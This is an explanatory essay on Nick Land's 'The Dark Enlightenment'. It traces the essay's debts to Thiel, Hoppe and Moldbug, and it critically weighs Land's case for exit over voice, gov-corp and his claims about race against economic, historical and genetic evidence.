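# Nick Land's "The Dark Enlightenment" and the case for exit over voice

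## What is "The Dark Enlightenment", and what did it take from Peter Thiel?

*The Dark Enlightenment* is a long essay against democracy that the English philosopher Nick Land published online in instalments in 2012. Land argues that democratic government cannot be reformed from within, because voters and politicians encourage each other to consume what a society has built up, and that the sensible response is to leave. Much of the essay explains the ideas of Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer who blogged under the pen name Mencius Moldbug. The essay became a founding text of neoreaction, an anti-democratic and anti-egalitarian movement that grew out of blogs from 2007 on.

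Land (born in 1962) taught continental philosophy at the University of Warwick from 1987. He and Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit there, a group that mixed philosophy with science fiction, computing and the occult. He wrote mainly about capitalism, which he saw as a process that speeds itself up and dissolves whatever stands in its way. His work strongly influenced accelerationism, the view that one should hasten this process instead of restraining it. This writing was not conservative. McKenzie Wark, in Verso Books' *On Nick Land*, recounts an early piece in which Land attacked nationalism and patriarchy as a kind of inbreeding that maintains a global apartheid. He resigned from Warwick in 1998 and later moved to Shanghai. According to The Awl's *The Darkness Before the Right*, he emerged openly as a far-right thinker only after the move. He worked there as an editor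 for Urbanatomy and blogged at Urban Future, according to a biography from the conference Incredible Machines.

The instalments came out on the website of the magazine That's Shanghai. Part 1 was online by early March 2012, since Land added a note on March 7 warning readers that a Benjamin Franklin quotation was bogus. By December the whole series had disappeared from the site. The blogger Malcolm Pollack (2012) reported this in *Darker*, and his readers traded saved copies in the comments. In November 2022, Imperium Press published Land's *The Dark Enlightenment* (2022) as a 114-page paperback, with a new essay by Land on the writing and impact of the original.

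"The Dark Enlightenment" has ten instalments and, according to The Awl, runs to more than 27,000 words. Part 1, "Neo-reactionaries head for the exit", makes the case for leaving democracy and introduces Moldbug's alternative to it. In Part 2, Land treats Greece under the euro as democracy's natural end and takes up Moldbug's claim that progressive belief is Puritan Christianity without God. Part 3 continues that argument in discussing tolerance, "hate" and welfare. Part 4 turns to white nationalism and is followed by six further pieces, 4a to 4f, which Land introduces as a "sub-digression into racial terror". Part 4 and these six pieces, which are mostly about race, make up more than half of the text.

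The essay also gave the movement one of its names. Land opens by playing on the word "enlightenment", which in its eighteenth-century sense includes a belief in progress, so a reactionary "dark enlightenment" is nearly a contradiction in terms. By December 2012, Pollack was writing of "what is now being called" the Dark Enlightenment, meaning the movement and not just the essay. The term "neo-reactionary" is older: the economist Arnold Kling used it for Moldbug and like-minded writers in 2010, and Land puts it in the title of Part 1 without claiming it as his own.

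### Exit and voice

Land's argument relies on two terms from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. When a firm, an association or a state starts to do its job badly, the people who depend on it can leave, which Hirschman called "exit", or stay and complain, vote or organise, which he called "voice". Parents at a failing state school, for example, may move their child to another school or demand changes from the governors.

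Hirschman was most interested in how exit and voice affect each other. Ilya Somin, in Cato Unbound's *Why Digital Exit Rights Are Not Enough* (2020), restates the worry with the same example: the parents best able to press for reform may be the first to leave, and then the school is under less pressure and the remaining children languish. But the possibility of exit can also strengthen voice, because a head teacher has more reason to listen to parents who could take their children elsewhere. Hirschman had no general preference for either and was concerned with repair. In a passage that Cato Unbound quotes, he wrote that every society lives with a certain amount of failure but must find forces within itself that bring as many of the faltering as possible back to proper behaviour.

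Libertarians had leaned towards exit long before Land. In *Exit and Voice*, Kevin Carson describes this as an old habit of the movement's right wing. Carson, who writes from its left, doesn't object to exit itself, since getting round a bad policy is often easier than changing it. But he wants a mixture of exit and voice.

### The Cato Unbound exchange of April 2009

Cato Unbound is an online magazine of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. In *About this Issue* for April 2009, its editors contrasted the strategy of patiently persuading voters and officials with that of building a libertarian community from scratch.

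Patri Friedman, a grandson of the economist Milton Friedman and then head of the Seasteading Institute, wrote Cato Unbound's lead essay, *Beyond Folk Activism* (2009). "Folk activism" is his name for the instinct to change politics by talking to people. He argues that this instinct suited hunter-gatherer bands, where tens of allies could change how meat was shared, but makes little sense where success takes tens of millions. He also argues that elections are hopeless for libertarians, because at most 16% of people share their beliefs, according to surveys, and because candidates who refuse to sell favours raise less money.

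Friedman then looks at government as an industry in which each country holds a monopoly over its territory. A newcomer can enter the market only by winning a war, an election or a revolution, and customers find it expensive and emotionally hard to switch. Firms in that position exploit their customers, and the remedy is more competition, as an economist would suggest for any such market. Seasteads, floating cities on the open ocean, would make it far cheaper to found a state. Their buildings could detach and float away, so residents could leave a country and take their homes with them.

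He thinks nobody can know in advance which form of government is best, so he wants many small trials, with different societies for people who want different things. He admits that the sea is expensive and dangerous and that existing states may interfere. Another difficulty, which Brian Doherty raised in the same issue, is that seasteading needs some folk activism of its own, since somebody has to convince many people that it is a good idea.

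A week after Friedman, Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook, published *The Education of a Libertarian* (Cato Unbound, 2009). He writes that he still holds the libertarian beliefs of his teens but has changed his mind about how to advance them: "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." He bases this partly on his own experience. The student newspaper he started at Stanford had mainly reached people who already agreed with it. As a young lawyer and trader in Manhattan, he came to think that capitalism "simply is not that popular with the crowd". He blames the later financial crisis on debt and on a government that insured people against their own risks, and says the response was more debt and more government.

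Thiel makes his historical argument in a single paragraph. He writes that the slump of 1920–21 was the last American depression that did not lead to massive government intervention, and that the 1920s were the last decade in which one could be genuinely optimistic about politics. Since then, he argues, the growth in welfare beneficiaries and the extension of the vote to women have made "capitalist democracy" an oxymoron, because both groups are "notoriously tough for libertarians".

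Readers focused on the remark about women. On May 1 Thiel replied in Cato Unbound's *Your Suffrage Isn’t in Danger. Your Other Rights Are* (2009) that it would be absurd to suggest that women will lose the vote or that this would solve anything. He said he did not think any class of people should be disenfranchised and had only been making a commonplace observation about the gender gap in voting. His reply answers the charge that he wanted to take votes away, but it does not retract the essay's claim that capitalism and a wide franchise do not go together. He added that he had "little hope that voting will make things better".

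That claim also depends on a rather narrow sense of "freedom". If freedom means low taxes and lightly regulated markets, then an electorate that wants pensions and bank rescues threatens it. But women who gained the vote in 1920 also gained a freedom, and Thiel does not weigh that freedom against economic freedom.

His way out is an escape from politics "in all its forms", and he looks to three technologies for it:

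- Cyberspace. PayPal's founders had wanted a currency free from government control, and companies like Facebook make room for communities that ignore national borders. The weakness is that an escape into a virtual world "may be more imaginary than real".
- Outer space. The frontier is limitless, but rockets have improved so little since the 1960s that he expects no libertarian future there before the second half of this century.
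- Seasteading. He judges it more tentative than the Internet and much more realistic than space travel, and he supports it.

Thiel does not promise that any of these will work. He warns against the idea that technology has "a momentum or will of its own" and describes a deadly race between technology and politics that one person's effort might decide. The following year, he gave a reason for exit that is closer to Hirschman's. In *We Are in a Surprisingly Libertarian Moment*, an interview with Tim Cavanaugh, he said California would be in much worse shape if people were not allowed to leave. On this view, the option to leave helps even those who stay.

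Thiel's essay does not contain the words "exit" and "voice". Arnold Kling introduced them at Econlib (2009) about two weeks later, three years before Land. Kling agreed that the "voice" option looked bleak for libertarians and preferred exit, but he did not want to live on a seastead or in New Hampshire, where another group of libertarians was gathering. He thought the threat to leave was "probably too costly to carry out" and proposed supporting charities, churches, charter schools and other institutions that compete with government.

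### Lind's reply, and what Land made of it

In August 2011 the political writer Michael Lind attacked this line of thought in Salon's *Why libertarians apologize for autocracy*. Lind recalls the economist Ludwig von Mises praising fascism in 1927, and Friedrich Hayek telling a Chilean interviewer that he would prefer a liberal dictatorship to a democracy without liberalism. He then discusses Friedman and Kling, but not Thiel, although Land's account of the exchange gives the impression that he does. Lind mainly argues that every advanced democracy devotes between a third and a half of its GDP to government because most populations, given the vote, choose social insurance and a good deal of regulation. He therefore agrees with libertarians that democracy is incompatible with their programme, and concludes that there is no reason to pay attention to them.

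Several of them answered that Lind had offered a false choice. Roderick Long, in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Libertarians In Jackboots?*, objected that one can oppose democracy without wanting autocracy, since there is a third option in which neither the many nor the few dictate to anybody. Friedman's own blog, Thousand Nations, made the same argument in *Is Democracy the End of History?* (2011), where Zachary Caceres quoted Long's remark that libertarians oppose democracy "because it is too much like autocracy". The Cato Institute's *Lind’s Labors Lost, Cont’d* disputed Lind's history, arguing that Mises and Hayek held quite different views of democracy from the ones he attributed to them.

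Land takes up none of these defences. He calls the 2009 discussion a "milestone", quotes Thiel's sentence about freedom and democracy, quotes Lind's closing paragraph, and says that Lind and the neo-reactionaries broadly agree. They agree less than he claims. Lind describes a level of government that voters have chosen. Nothing in his essay supports Land's stronger claim of a "vector", a one-way movement in which parties buy votes, thrifty politicians lose, and no election can reverse the growth of the state.

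Land also passes over the part of Lind's argument that is most awkward for him. Lind writes that the most successful authoritarian capitalist regimes have been highly interventionist, with state-controlled banks, tariffs and subsidies. His examples are China, and South Korea and Taiwan before they became democracies. If he is right, getting rid of democracy does not by itself produce a small state. Land does quote Moldbug's counter-examples of Hong Kong, Singapore and Dubai, but all three are trading cities, and it is not obvious how far they generalise.

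Having accepted that libertarians will always be outvoted, Land argues that speaking up is pointless, because "making oneself heard means more politics". He considers "Voice-vs-Exit" a more important choice now than the one between equality and liberty, and he quotes Friedman calling free exit "the only Universal Human Right". Land treats voice and exit as rivals, and he sums up the well-run state as "No voice, free exit." Hirschman, whom Part 1 does not mention, saw them as two ways to correct an institution, each of which could help or hinder the other.

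A table at the end of Part 3 gives authoritarian capitalism low voice, high exit and typical growth of 5–10%, and social democracy high voice, high exit and growth of 0–3%. Land cites no data for these figures. The high exit mark for social democracy is odd, because Friedman complained that citizens find it too hard to switch governments. If people can already leave a social democracy easily, as the table implies, then Land's objection is to voice itself.

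"The Dark Enlightenment" takes little from Thiel, only one sentence and the idea that libertarians should escape politics instead of trying to win at it. Part 1 leaves out women's votes, Thiel's clarification, and all three technologies. It also leaves out his warning against ascribing a will to technology, which would have conflicted with Land's work in the 1990s, when he described capitalism as a process that drives itself.

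Thiel offers no general theory of why democracies decay and does not say who should govern instead. Land takes his theory from the economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe, whose book *Democracy: The God That Failed* was on Friedman's reading list in 2009. Hoppe argues that elected politicians are temporary caretakers of a country they do not own, and so have every reason to use it up. Land follows Moldbug on who should govern. Moldbug would turn the state into a company with shareholders, a chief executive, and residents as its customers. Friedman had also called citizens customers, but he wanted a market in which people could try out any form of government, whereas Moldbug has already chosen one. Land's long sections on race have no counterpart in Thiel's essay, though they reuse the vocabulary of Part 1. Land describes white flight, the departure of white Americans from the inner cities, as "all exit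 and no voice".

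## Why does Land want exit instead of reform, and does the argument hold?

Land claims that elected rulers plunder because their time in office is short, and that voters can make other people bear the consequences of their choices. He thinks no constitution can restrain a state, so he concludes that it is better to give the state owners and let dissatisfied residents leave. These claims are fairly independent, so a reader could accept the first and reject the last.

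### The ruler as caretaker

Hans-Hermann Hoppe would like to abolish the state and leave law and protection to private firms. But he prefers monarchy to democracy, because a king owns the country and an elected politician is only its caretaker. In the passage that Land quotes in *The Dark Enlightenment*, the politician owns the country's "current use" but not its "capital stock". Hoppe thinks kings and politicians both exploit their subjects, but politicians do so with less regard for what will be left.

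Suppose, to use invented numbers, that light taxation brings a ruler 100 a year forever, while stripping the economy brings 600 within four years and nothing afterwards. An owner who discounts future income at 5% a year values the income from light taxation at 100/0.05 = 2,000, so he taxes lightly. A caretaker with a four-year term gets 400 from light taxation and 600 from stripping, so he strips the economy. He is no greedier than the owner, but he has no stake in what happens after his term ends.

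Land adds that party rivalry gives a government reason to destroy what it cannot steal, because whatever it leaves behind goes to opponents who will use it against them. On his account, a party even gains when a disaster arrives under the next government. He then extends the argument from politicians to society as a whole, using "time preference", the economist's term for how strongly someone prefers goods now to goods later. Land equates civilisation with falling time preference and says that democracy raises it until voters and politicians alike consume everything now.

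He calls this "evident historical fact" but measures nothing. Several of the quotations from famous men in Part 1 are misattributed: nobody has found the line about mob rule in Jefferson's writings or the one about the average voter in Churchill's, and Land's note of March 7 disowned the one from Franklin. Another neoreactionary blogger, Michael Anissimov, did cite a study for the claim that time preference is rising. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander looked it up for Slate Star Codex's *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ*, a long critique of the movement from 2013, and found that it compares countries and not periods. The only comparison over time went the other way. In 2011, 68% of an American sample chose to wait for a larger reward, against about 41% of students in an earlier survey, though Alexander thinks the interval far too short to mean anything. (He later wrote that he no longer endorsed everything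 in the FAQ.)

In the worked example, the result depends on how long the ruler expects to hold power, not on whether he is a king. A king who expects to lose his throne in four years has the same incentives as the caretaker, so he also strips the country. A party that expects ten years in office does better by taxing lightly.

The economist Mancur Olson made this point long before Land, in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). He starts with a villager in southern Italy who preferred monarchy because a king owns the country and, like the owner of a house, fixes the wiring when it goes wrong. Olson saw some truth in this. A warlord who settles down and monopolises theft will take only part of what people produce, because he wants them to produce something next year. Olson calls him a "stationary bandit" and considers him much better than a series of roving ones. But a ruler who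 expects a short reign gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the taxes it would yield him before his reign ends.

Kings often had reason to expect a short reign. Alexander counts only about thirty of eighty-four Roman emperors who died of remotely natural causes. Moldbug argued that Elizabeth I could be mild because her enemies could remove her only by killing her. Alexander replies that this makes losing power fatal but doesn't make a ruler more secure.

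Olson concedes to Hoppe's side that if a country is going to have an autocrat, a hereditary one may be best, because he cares what his heirs will inherit. He also concedes that elected politicians may have even shorter horizons than the typical autocrat. But in a settled democracy, property doesn't depend on politicians' patience, because independent courts protect it even from the government, and people set up trusts for their great-grandchildren. An absolute ruler can overrule any judge, so nobody can fully believe his promise not to confiscate property. Olson writes that there is no historical example of a long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who respected their subjects' property and contracts.

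He also answers the idea that voters will always vote for more plunder. Suppose revenue peaks at a tax rate of one third. At that rate, the last dollar of tax shrinks national income by three dollars. An autocrat who takes a third of everything loses one dollar of revenue as a result, so he just breaks even. A majority that controls the taxes and also earns a third of national income in the market loses that dollar and another dollar in earnings, so it does better with a lower rate. This holds only for a broad majority. A lobby whose members earn 1% of national income has reason to keep pressing for favours until they cost society a hundred times what the lobby gains. Land's account of democratic looting therefore fits lobbies rather well but electorates badly.

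### Voting on the consequences

Land's second argument is that people learn from bad choices in a market because they suffer the consequences and so have a reason to change. In a democracy, he writes, "You decide what you do, but then vote on the consequences", and the losses are pooled centrally, so nobody feels them.

He illustrates this with Greece, which was in the middle of its debt crisis when he wrote. If Greece had kept its own currency, a government that overspent would have had to pay more to borrow, and the higher rates would have been a warning. Inside the euro it could borrow at close to German rates, so it didn't get that warning. Land says any Greek party would have been foolish not to run on the platform "Live like Hellenes and pay like Germans".

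Cheap credit did help Greek governments run up debts, but it is hard to blame this on democracy. The European Central Bank is independent of voters by design, and private investors, who don't answer to voters either, misjudged the risk of lending to Greece. Greeks could vote for a party that promised to spend, but they had no vote in Germany on who would pay. When lenders panicked, interest rates rose sharply and Greeks went through years of cuts and unemployment. An autocracy that had joined the euro would have had the same cheap credit, so Greece is a better argument against sharing a currency without sharing a budget than against democracy.

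In Part 3, Land generalises the point into an "iron law": "Whatever is subsidized is promoted." He applies it to rescued corporations as well as to people on welfare. Economists know a milder version as moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. How much less is an empirical question, and the answer varies from case to case. Land also concedes that disadvantage is in large part, "perhaps overwhelmingly large part", sheer misfortune. He says this makes no difference to incentives, but it does. If someone is poor because of an illness they did nothing to cause, taking away their support won't teach them to choose better.

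The only figure Land gives is an estimate, cited by the journalist Megan McArdle, that generous pensions explain 50 to 60% of the gap between European and American birth rates, because people with a secure old age have fewer children. That may be right, but Singapore, one of Moldbug's models, had the lowest fertility of the 224 countries in the ranking that Alexander cites.

Elections also give rulers feedback, though slowly. Voters who are unhappy with a government can say why and can dismiss it. Land would remove both powers, so rulers would learn mainly from departures, which show that something is wrong but not what it is.

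### Does democracy slow growth?

Land has to explain why most of the richest countries are democracies. He argues that industry made them rich before they became democratic, and that democracy lives off that wealth: "Democracy consumes progress." He concedes that the question deserves an argument based on data.

When he wrote, the data did not clearly contradict him. As Marginal Revolution's *Is Democracy Doomed?* (2019) recalls, research on whether democracy causes growth had found at best weak effects. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, argue that much of this work had overlooked a slump. Countries tend to democratise just after their economies have shrunk, so a simple comparison of new democracies with other countries mixes up the effects of democracy with those of the slump. They followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, a period for which they count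 122 transitions to democracy and 71 away from it, and tried three methods:

- They controlled for each country's fixed characteristics and for its GDP in previous years. Twenty-five years after a lasting transition, GDP per person was about 20% higher than it would otherwise have been.
- They modelled which countries were likely to democratise, given their recent GDP, and compared those that did with similar ones that did not. This gave 20–25%.
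- They used the fact that democracy spreads in regional waves. A wave that starts elsewhere in the region can push a country towards democracy for reasons unrelated to its own economic prospects. This gave about 25%.

An extra 20% over 25 years is about 0.7 percentage points of growth a year. That is a modest gain, but Land's theory predicts a loss. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that investment, schooling and health care improve after democratisation, although they are less sure of these results. Hoppe's theory predicts that democracy's caretakers would run down all three. Acemoglu and colleagues do not find that democracy holds back poor countries.

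The study compares the average new democracy with the average non-democracy, so Land could reply that a state as well run as Singapore would outperform both. Its fifty years of data also can't rule out a slower decay, but they don't support his description of democracy as a parasite.

Land's own growth figures come from his table of regimes, which is partly a joke:

| Regime | Typical growth | Voice | Exit |
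|---|---|---|---|
| Communist tyranny | about 0% | low | low |
| Authoritarian capitalism | 5–10% | low | high |
| Social democracy | 0–3% | high | high |
| "Zombie apocalypse" | none given | high, but "mostly useless screaming" | high, with fuel, ammunition and dried food |

Land presents these regimes as stages, each turning into the next. His ratings for social democracy give no reason to think that a country must silence its citizens to let them leave.

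The growth column mostly compares poor countries with rich ones. A poor country can grow fast by copying existing machines and methods, while a rich one has to wait for new ones. Alexander makes this objection to Anissimov, who credited the Austro-Hungarian monarchy with growth of 1.76% a year when Britain grew by 1%. Alexander replies that Austria-Hungary was backward and had more room to grow. A fair test would compare democracies and autocracies at the same level of income. Land also notes that his growth figures assume a "moderately competent population", which lets him explain away any authoritarian state that stays poor.

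### The state as a company

Land follows Moldbug in thinking that a constitution can't limit a democracy that governs badly. Somebody has to interpret the constitution, and whoever has the last word on its meaning is the real sovereign. Land also thinks that separate branches of government eventually merge, and that libertarians can't abolish the state because it is worth too much to the people who run it.

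Moldbug therefore proposes to make their ownership official. The first step is to work out who really holds power in a democracy, by tracing who can grant political favours and what people pay for them. The second is to convert these privileges into shares that their holders can sell. Voters get some shares too, insofar as they are worth bribing, though Land expects their portion to be derisory. The shareholders elect a board, which hires and fires the managers. Moldbug calls this system neo-cameralism, after the cameralist administration of eighteenth-century German states such as Frederick the Great's Prussia. Land calls the resulting company-state "gov-corp".

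The shares are meant to solve Hoppe's problem. Unlike a caretaker, a shareholder can sell a claim on the country's future profits, and the price depends on the profits that buyers expect. Even an investor who plans to sell next year therefore wants the company to look likely to stay healthy for decades.

Alexander doubts that this works well in practice. The average chief executive stays 6.8 years, less than a two-term president, and often earns bonuses for short-term profit. The average investor holds a share for about seven months. He says that at a 10% discount rate, everything thirty or more years away accounts for just 4% of the share price. The figure is closer to 6% if profits stay level, but this hardly changes his point. His example is Lehman Brothers, whose traders collected yearly bonuses on loans that later ruined the bank.

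Shareholders also need somebody to enforce their rights, a point Alexander returned to in Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out*. The head of Apple can't keep the profits for himself, because the American government would stop him. Company law works because a state enforces it, and a sovereign company has no state above it. Moldbug argues that a constitution is worthless because the people with the guns can reinterpret it, but by that reasoning they can reinterpret a share register as well.

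Moldbug foresaw this difficulty and proposed to solve it with cryptography. Every government weapon, down to small arms, would need an authorisation code to fire. If a general or a chief executive rebelled, the board could disable his troops' weapons and leave the loyal units armed. When a commenter at Econlib (2009) objected that soldiers might side with a mob or that generals might fight each other for the revenues, Moldbug replied that "technology obviates loyalty".

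Alexander objects that the signal controlling the guns can be jammed. If the guns still fire without it, mutineers can jam it and keep fighting. If they don't, a foreign army can jam it and invade while the guns are disabled. The locks also do nothing against guerrillas who bring their own weapons.

Even if the locks work perfectly, they protect the shareholders against everyone else, including the residents, who hold no codes. Whether residents live well then depends on whether treating them well is profitable. Alexander gives the Congo Free State as a warning. King Leopold II of Belgium ruled it directly and used forced labour to extract ivory and rubber, and Alexander cites estimates of two to fifteen million deaths. The killing stopped because Belgians forced Leopold to hand the colony over to their elected parliament, under which conditions improved, and not because it had become unprofitable.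 In the worked example, an owner also strips a country if doing so brings in more than 2,000.

Moldbug admits to a version of this, which he calls the "dire problem". He observes that millions of California's residents would be financial liabilities to an owner, and that killing them would raise the state's market value. He rules this out because, he says, a royal government obeys the law, has a reputation to keep and answers to God. For people who cannot earn a living, he proposes make-work jobs, guardians and, as a last resort, confinement in a virtual world, perhaps in a sealed pod. Alexander replies that a government that makes the law can change it. The design is meant to free the ruler from needing the public's consent, but that need is what would bind him to a promise to protect them.

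### Can residents count on leaving?

Under the rule "No voice, free exit", residents' only real protection is being able to leave. But Land has just argued that nobody can make a sovereign do anything, so free exit is only a promise by the company, and Olson's doubt about autocrats' promises fully applies to it. The company has the strongest reason to break that promise when productive people are leaving in large numbers, which is also when residents most need it kept. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to stop such departures.

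Moldbug relies on competition between states to discourage harsh rule. In *Patchwork* (2008), he imagines a world divided into a great many small company-states. According to a reader's review, *The Weaver Reads reviewed Patchwork by Mencius Moldbug*, the investors live outside the territory, the company may expel residents who contribute too little, and residents may leave whenever they like if another state accepts them. A company that treated its residents harshly would get a bad reputation and attract no new residents.

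This answer is reasonable for a state that depends on attracting newcomers, as Dubai does. It is weaker for a state that already has a large population and earns more from oil or mines than from its people. The states might also agree not to take each other's residents, and no higher authority would exist to forbid it.

The need for a willing host matters just as much, because exit protects people roughly in proportion to how much some other state wants them. A company looking for profitable residents will compete for surgeons and engineers, but it has no reason to admit somebody who is old, ill or unskilled. Moldbug's owners would count these same people as liabilities at home.

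Moving is also expensive. Suppose a family would lose 50,000 by moving, counting selling the house, finding new jobs and living farther from friends. At a discount rate of 5%, its current state could charge it up to 2,500 a year more than the state next door, indefinitely, before the family would gain by leaving. Alexander points out that Americans can already get a passport cheaply and move between fifty states without permission, yet few do so for political reasons. He has heard neoreactionaries praise exit rights as a panacea, but never explain which ones people need that they don't already have.

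Defenders of exit can fairly say that few people have to move for the threat of leaving to work. A shop keeps its prices down to keep the customers who compare them, and the other customers benefit too. Thiel said something similar about California. But a shop charges everyone the same, whereas a government knows which residents own a house or look after an elderly parent. It could offer low taxes to those who can easily leave and recover the money from the rest.

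The people who can leave most easily tend to leave first, as the parents did at Hirschman's failing school. This weakens the complaints of those who stay in a democracy, while in a gov-corp complaints have no influence anyway. Moldbug's shareholders would at least see the departures in their share price, a warning that a state school doesn't get, but they might respond by closing the border.

None of this is an argument against exit as an addition to voice. Ilya Somin, a law professor and a libertarian, defends exit in that role and calls it "foot voting". A single ballot almost never decides an election, so most voters have little reason to study the issues. People choosing where to live get what they choose, so they take more care over the decision. Somin wants more decisions to work this way, through federalism and freer migration, but within liberal democracy. Like Land, he thinks voters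 know little, but he doesn't conclude that anyone should rule them unchecked. His version also includes a way to protect the right to leave. An American who moves to another state relies on a federal constitution, and on courts that will enforce it against the state they are leaving. Moldbug holds that no such limit on a sovereign can last, so the exit he offers has to work without that protection.

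## How does the essay get from democracy to race?

Land argues that democracy ruins every country that adopts it, so he has to explain why almost everyone believes in it. He adopts Moldbug's answer that the belief is a religion whose followers don't recognise it as one. Land considers human equality the religion's central dogma and race the subject on which its followers allow no questions.

### Puritans without God

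Moldbug calls this religion Universalism. He traces it to the English Dissenters, the Protestants who refused to conform to the Church of England, and to the Puritans who settled Massachusetts. Their descendants became Unitarians, then Transcendentalists like Emerson, then the Progressives of around 1900, and gradually stopped believing in God. The Cathedral is Moldbug's name for the universities, media and officials that now spread the belief. It works without a central leader because professors and journalists gain standing by agreeing with each other, and officials defer to them. Land sometimes uses the word more broadly, as in a passage quoted in The Awl, where it means whatever keeps capitalism from accelerating out of human control.

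Moldbug's main example is the biologist Richard Dawkins, who attacked religion in his 2006 book *The God Delusion*. Dawkins quotes the Victorian biologist Thomas Huxley, who wrote that black people would never reach the highest places in civilisation. Dawkins says that a modern Huxley would be the first to cringe at this, and that he quotes it only to show how the Zeitgeist, the spirit of the age, moves on. Moldbug thinks this Zeitgeist is the Puritans' Providence under a German name, because it always moves towards the good and nobody can test it. He then asks what evidence Dawkins has that all people are born with the same potential for mental development.

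*The Dark Enlightenment* grants that the belief that people are equally endowed may be true, but says people hold it as an article of faith and punish doubt as heresy. In Land's view, racism has taken the place of original sin. This matters for his case against democracy because anyone who assumes equal ability will see every unequal outcome as an injustice, and so as a reason for more government.

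Land misreports Dawkins as denying any serious connection between moral progress and biology. In *The God Delusion*, Dawkins partly credits evolutionary science with teaching people that other races share their humanity.

A bigger problem is that "equality" can mean equal rights or equal ability, and democracy needs only equal rights. Land grants that civilised life requires an expectation of equal treatment, and he ridicules only the idea that unequal results prove oppression. His example is a post from the feminist website Jezebel, which he treats as the purest form of the progressive faith. But one of his epigraphs comes from the conservative Andrew McCarthy, who affirms the equal dignity of every person whatever science finds about comparative intelligence. Someone who agrees with McCarthy can support democracy without forbidding any research.

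### Is the family tree right?

Historians support part of this claim. Robert Crunden's *Ministers of Reform* (1982) describes how many leading American Progressives grew up in devout Protestant homes and brought a preacher's zeal to social work, journalism and politics. But Daniel Rodgers's *Atlantic Crossings* (1998) showed that they took much of their programme from Europe, including city planning and social insurance. Bismarck, the conservative chancellor of a Prussian king, introduced compulsory health insurance in 1883, partly to weaken the socialists. The welfare state therefore comes partly from Prussia, whose earlier administration gave neo-cameralism its name.

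Belief in racial equality fits the family tree even less well. New England produced many abolitionists, but Thomas Leonard's *Illiberal Reformers* (2016) documents how readily Progressive economists took up eugenics and called for excluding immigrants they considered racially inferior. Land mentions this history and says that the civil rights era gave Progressives a chance to atone for it. If so, the central dogma of a supposedly four-hundred-year-old faith became secure only in the 1960s. Moldbug's tree also has side branches for Rousseau, utilitarianism, Reform Judaism and Marxism, and a pedigree that broad explains little about any one belief.

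Even a perfect account of the belief's Puritan origins would not show that it is false, just as chemistry's origins, partly in alchemy, do not discredit chemistry. Land's concession suggests a better argument. If people would believe in equal endowment whether or not it were true, their confidence is little evidence for it. That is a good reason to look at the evidence, but it does not support the opposite view. If Puritan ancestry did discredit equality, it would also discredit exit, since Land himself compares white flight to the Puritans' voyage to New England.

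It is also doubtful that the Cathedral governs. The Awl concedes that public spending has risen for a century and that sexual morals have loosened. But top tax rates, union membership and executive pay have not moved as one would expect if the left controlled policy.

### White nationalism as a "black hole"

Part 4 discusses a post in which Moldbug recommended a list of white nationalist blogs while denying that he was a white nationalist. Land describes the list as a descent from Lawrence Auster, a Christian traditionalist who defended an ethnic idea of the nation, to a blogger called Tanstaafl, who had decided that Jews were behind political correctness. White nationalists ask why they can't have the group politics that others have. They find that their attempts keep turning into Nazism, and conclude that somebody must be conspiring against them. Land calls this a "black hole" and sees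 no way out of it.

Land still credits such bloggers with an impressive amount of "credible fact", and he largely blames liberals for making them dangerous. He argues that when respectable people refuse to discuss group differences, they leave the subject to people who mix it with myth and paranoia. Germany before 1933 is evidence against this. Race was a respectable academic subject there, and Munich had a professor of racial hygiene, Fritz Lenz, from 1923. Open discussion did not make Nazism less dangerous, and it gave the Nazis a scientific vocabulary.

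Land's tone makes it hard to tell what he believes himself. He suggests, for example, that abhorrence of Hitler is becoming a world religion with Hitler as its inverted messiah, which is satire, although he means the comparison with religion. His positions on race are roughly these:

| Claim | Where Land stands |
|---|---|
| People are unequal in ability, and nothing can make them equal | Asserts it |
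| Stereotypes about groups are usually accurate as averages | Asserts it |
| There is a "Caucasian sub-species" | Asserts it in passing |
| IQ is the most troublesome human difference, because it predicts how people fare | Asserts it |
| Genes explain the gap in test scores between black and white Americans | Suggests it without stating it; quotes Moldbug, who calls the evidence "debatable" |
| Cousin marriage made some peoples clannish | Adopts it as a tentative theory |
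| Knowing someone's group adds nothing once you know the person | Asserts it |
| White nationalism and Nazism | Rejects both as self-defeating |

### What the genetics shows

Bloggers use the label "human biodiversity", or HBD, for the view that racial groups differ in intelligence and behaviour largely because of their genes. Land is right that ancestry leaves traces in DNA. In 2002 Noah Rosenberg and colleagues used 377 genetic markers to sort people from 52 populations into clusters that roughly matched the continents. But they found that 93 to 95% of genetic variation is between members of the same population. In 2023 the US National Academies told geneticists to stop using race as a stand-in for genetic variation, because racial categories are social and track ancestry badly. "African American", for instance, covers people with very different mixtures of African and European ancestry.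 This evidence does not support the idea of a Caucasian sub-species.

Twin studies do find that IQ is substantially heritable, but heritability describes differences within a group, not between groups. The geneticist Richard Lewontin illustrated this with two handfuls of mixed seed, one sown in rich soil and the other in poor soil. The differences in height within each plot may be entirely genetic, even though the difference between the plots comes entirely from the soil.

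Environment has clearly affected American test scores. William Dickens and James Flynn estimated in 2006 that black Americans had gained four to seven IQ points on white Americans between 1972 and 2002, far too quickly for genes to be the reason. As hereditarians point out, a gap remains and family income explains only part of it, but families with equal incomes may still differ in wealth, schools and neighbourhoods.

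Genetic evidence does not prove them right either. In 2018, James Lee and colleagues built a genetic score from the data of 1.1 million people of European ancestry. It accounted for 11 to 13% of the variation in schooling among people of that ancestry, but less than 2% among African Americans. A score that is so much less accurate for one group than for another can't show which has the better genes. In 2021, Kevin Bird used such scores to test whether natural selection had made the groups differ in intelligence, and found no evidence that it had.

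### Derbyshire and white flight

In February 2012 George Zimmerman, a neighbourhood watch volunteer in Florida, shot and killed Trayvon Martin, an unarmed black seventeen-year-old. Newspapers then wrote about "the talk", in which black parents warn their sons that strangers may see them as dangerous. In April John Derbyshire, a contributor to the conservative magazine National Review, published "The Talk: Nonblack Version" in another publication. He told his children to avoid crowds of black people they didn't know and not to stop for black strangers who seemed to need help. National Review dropped him within days.

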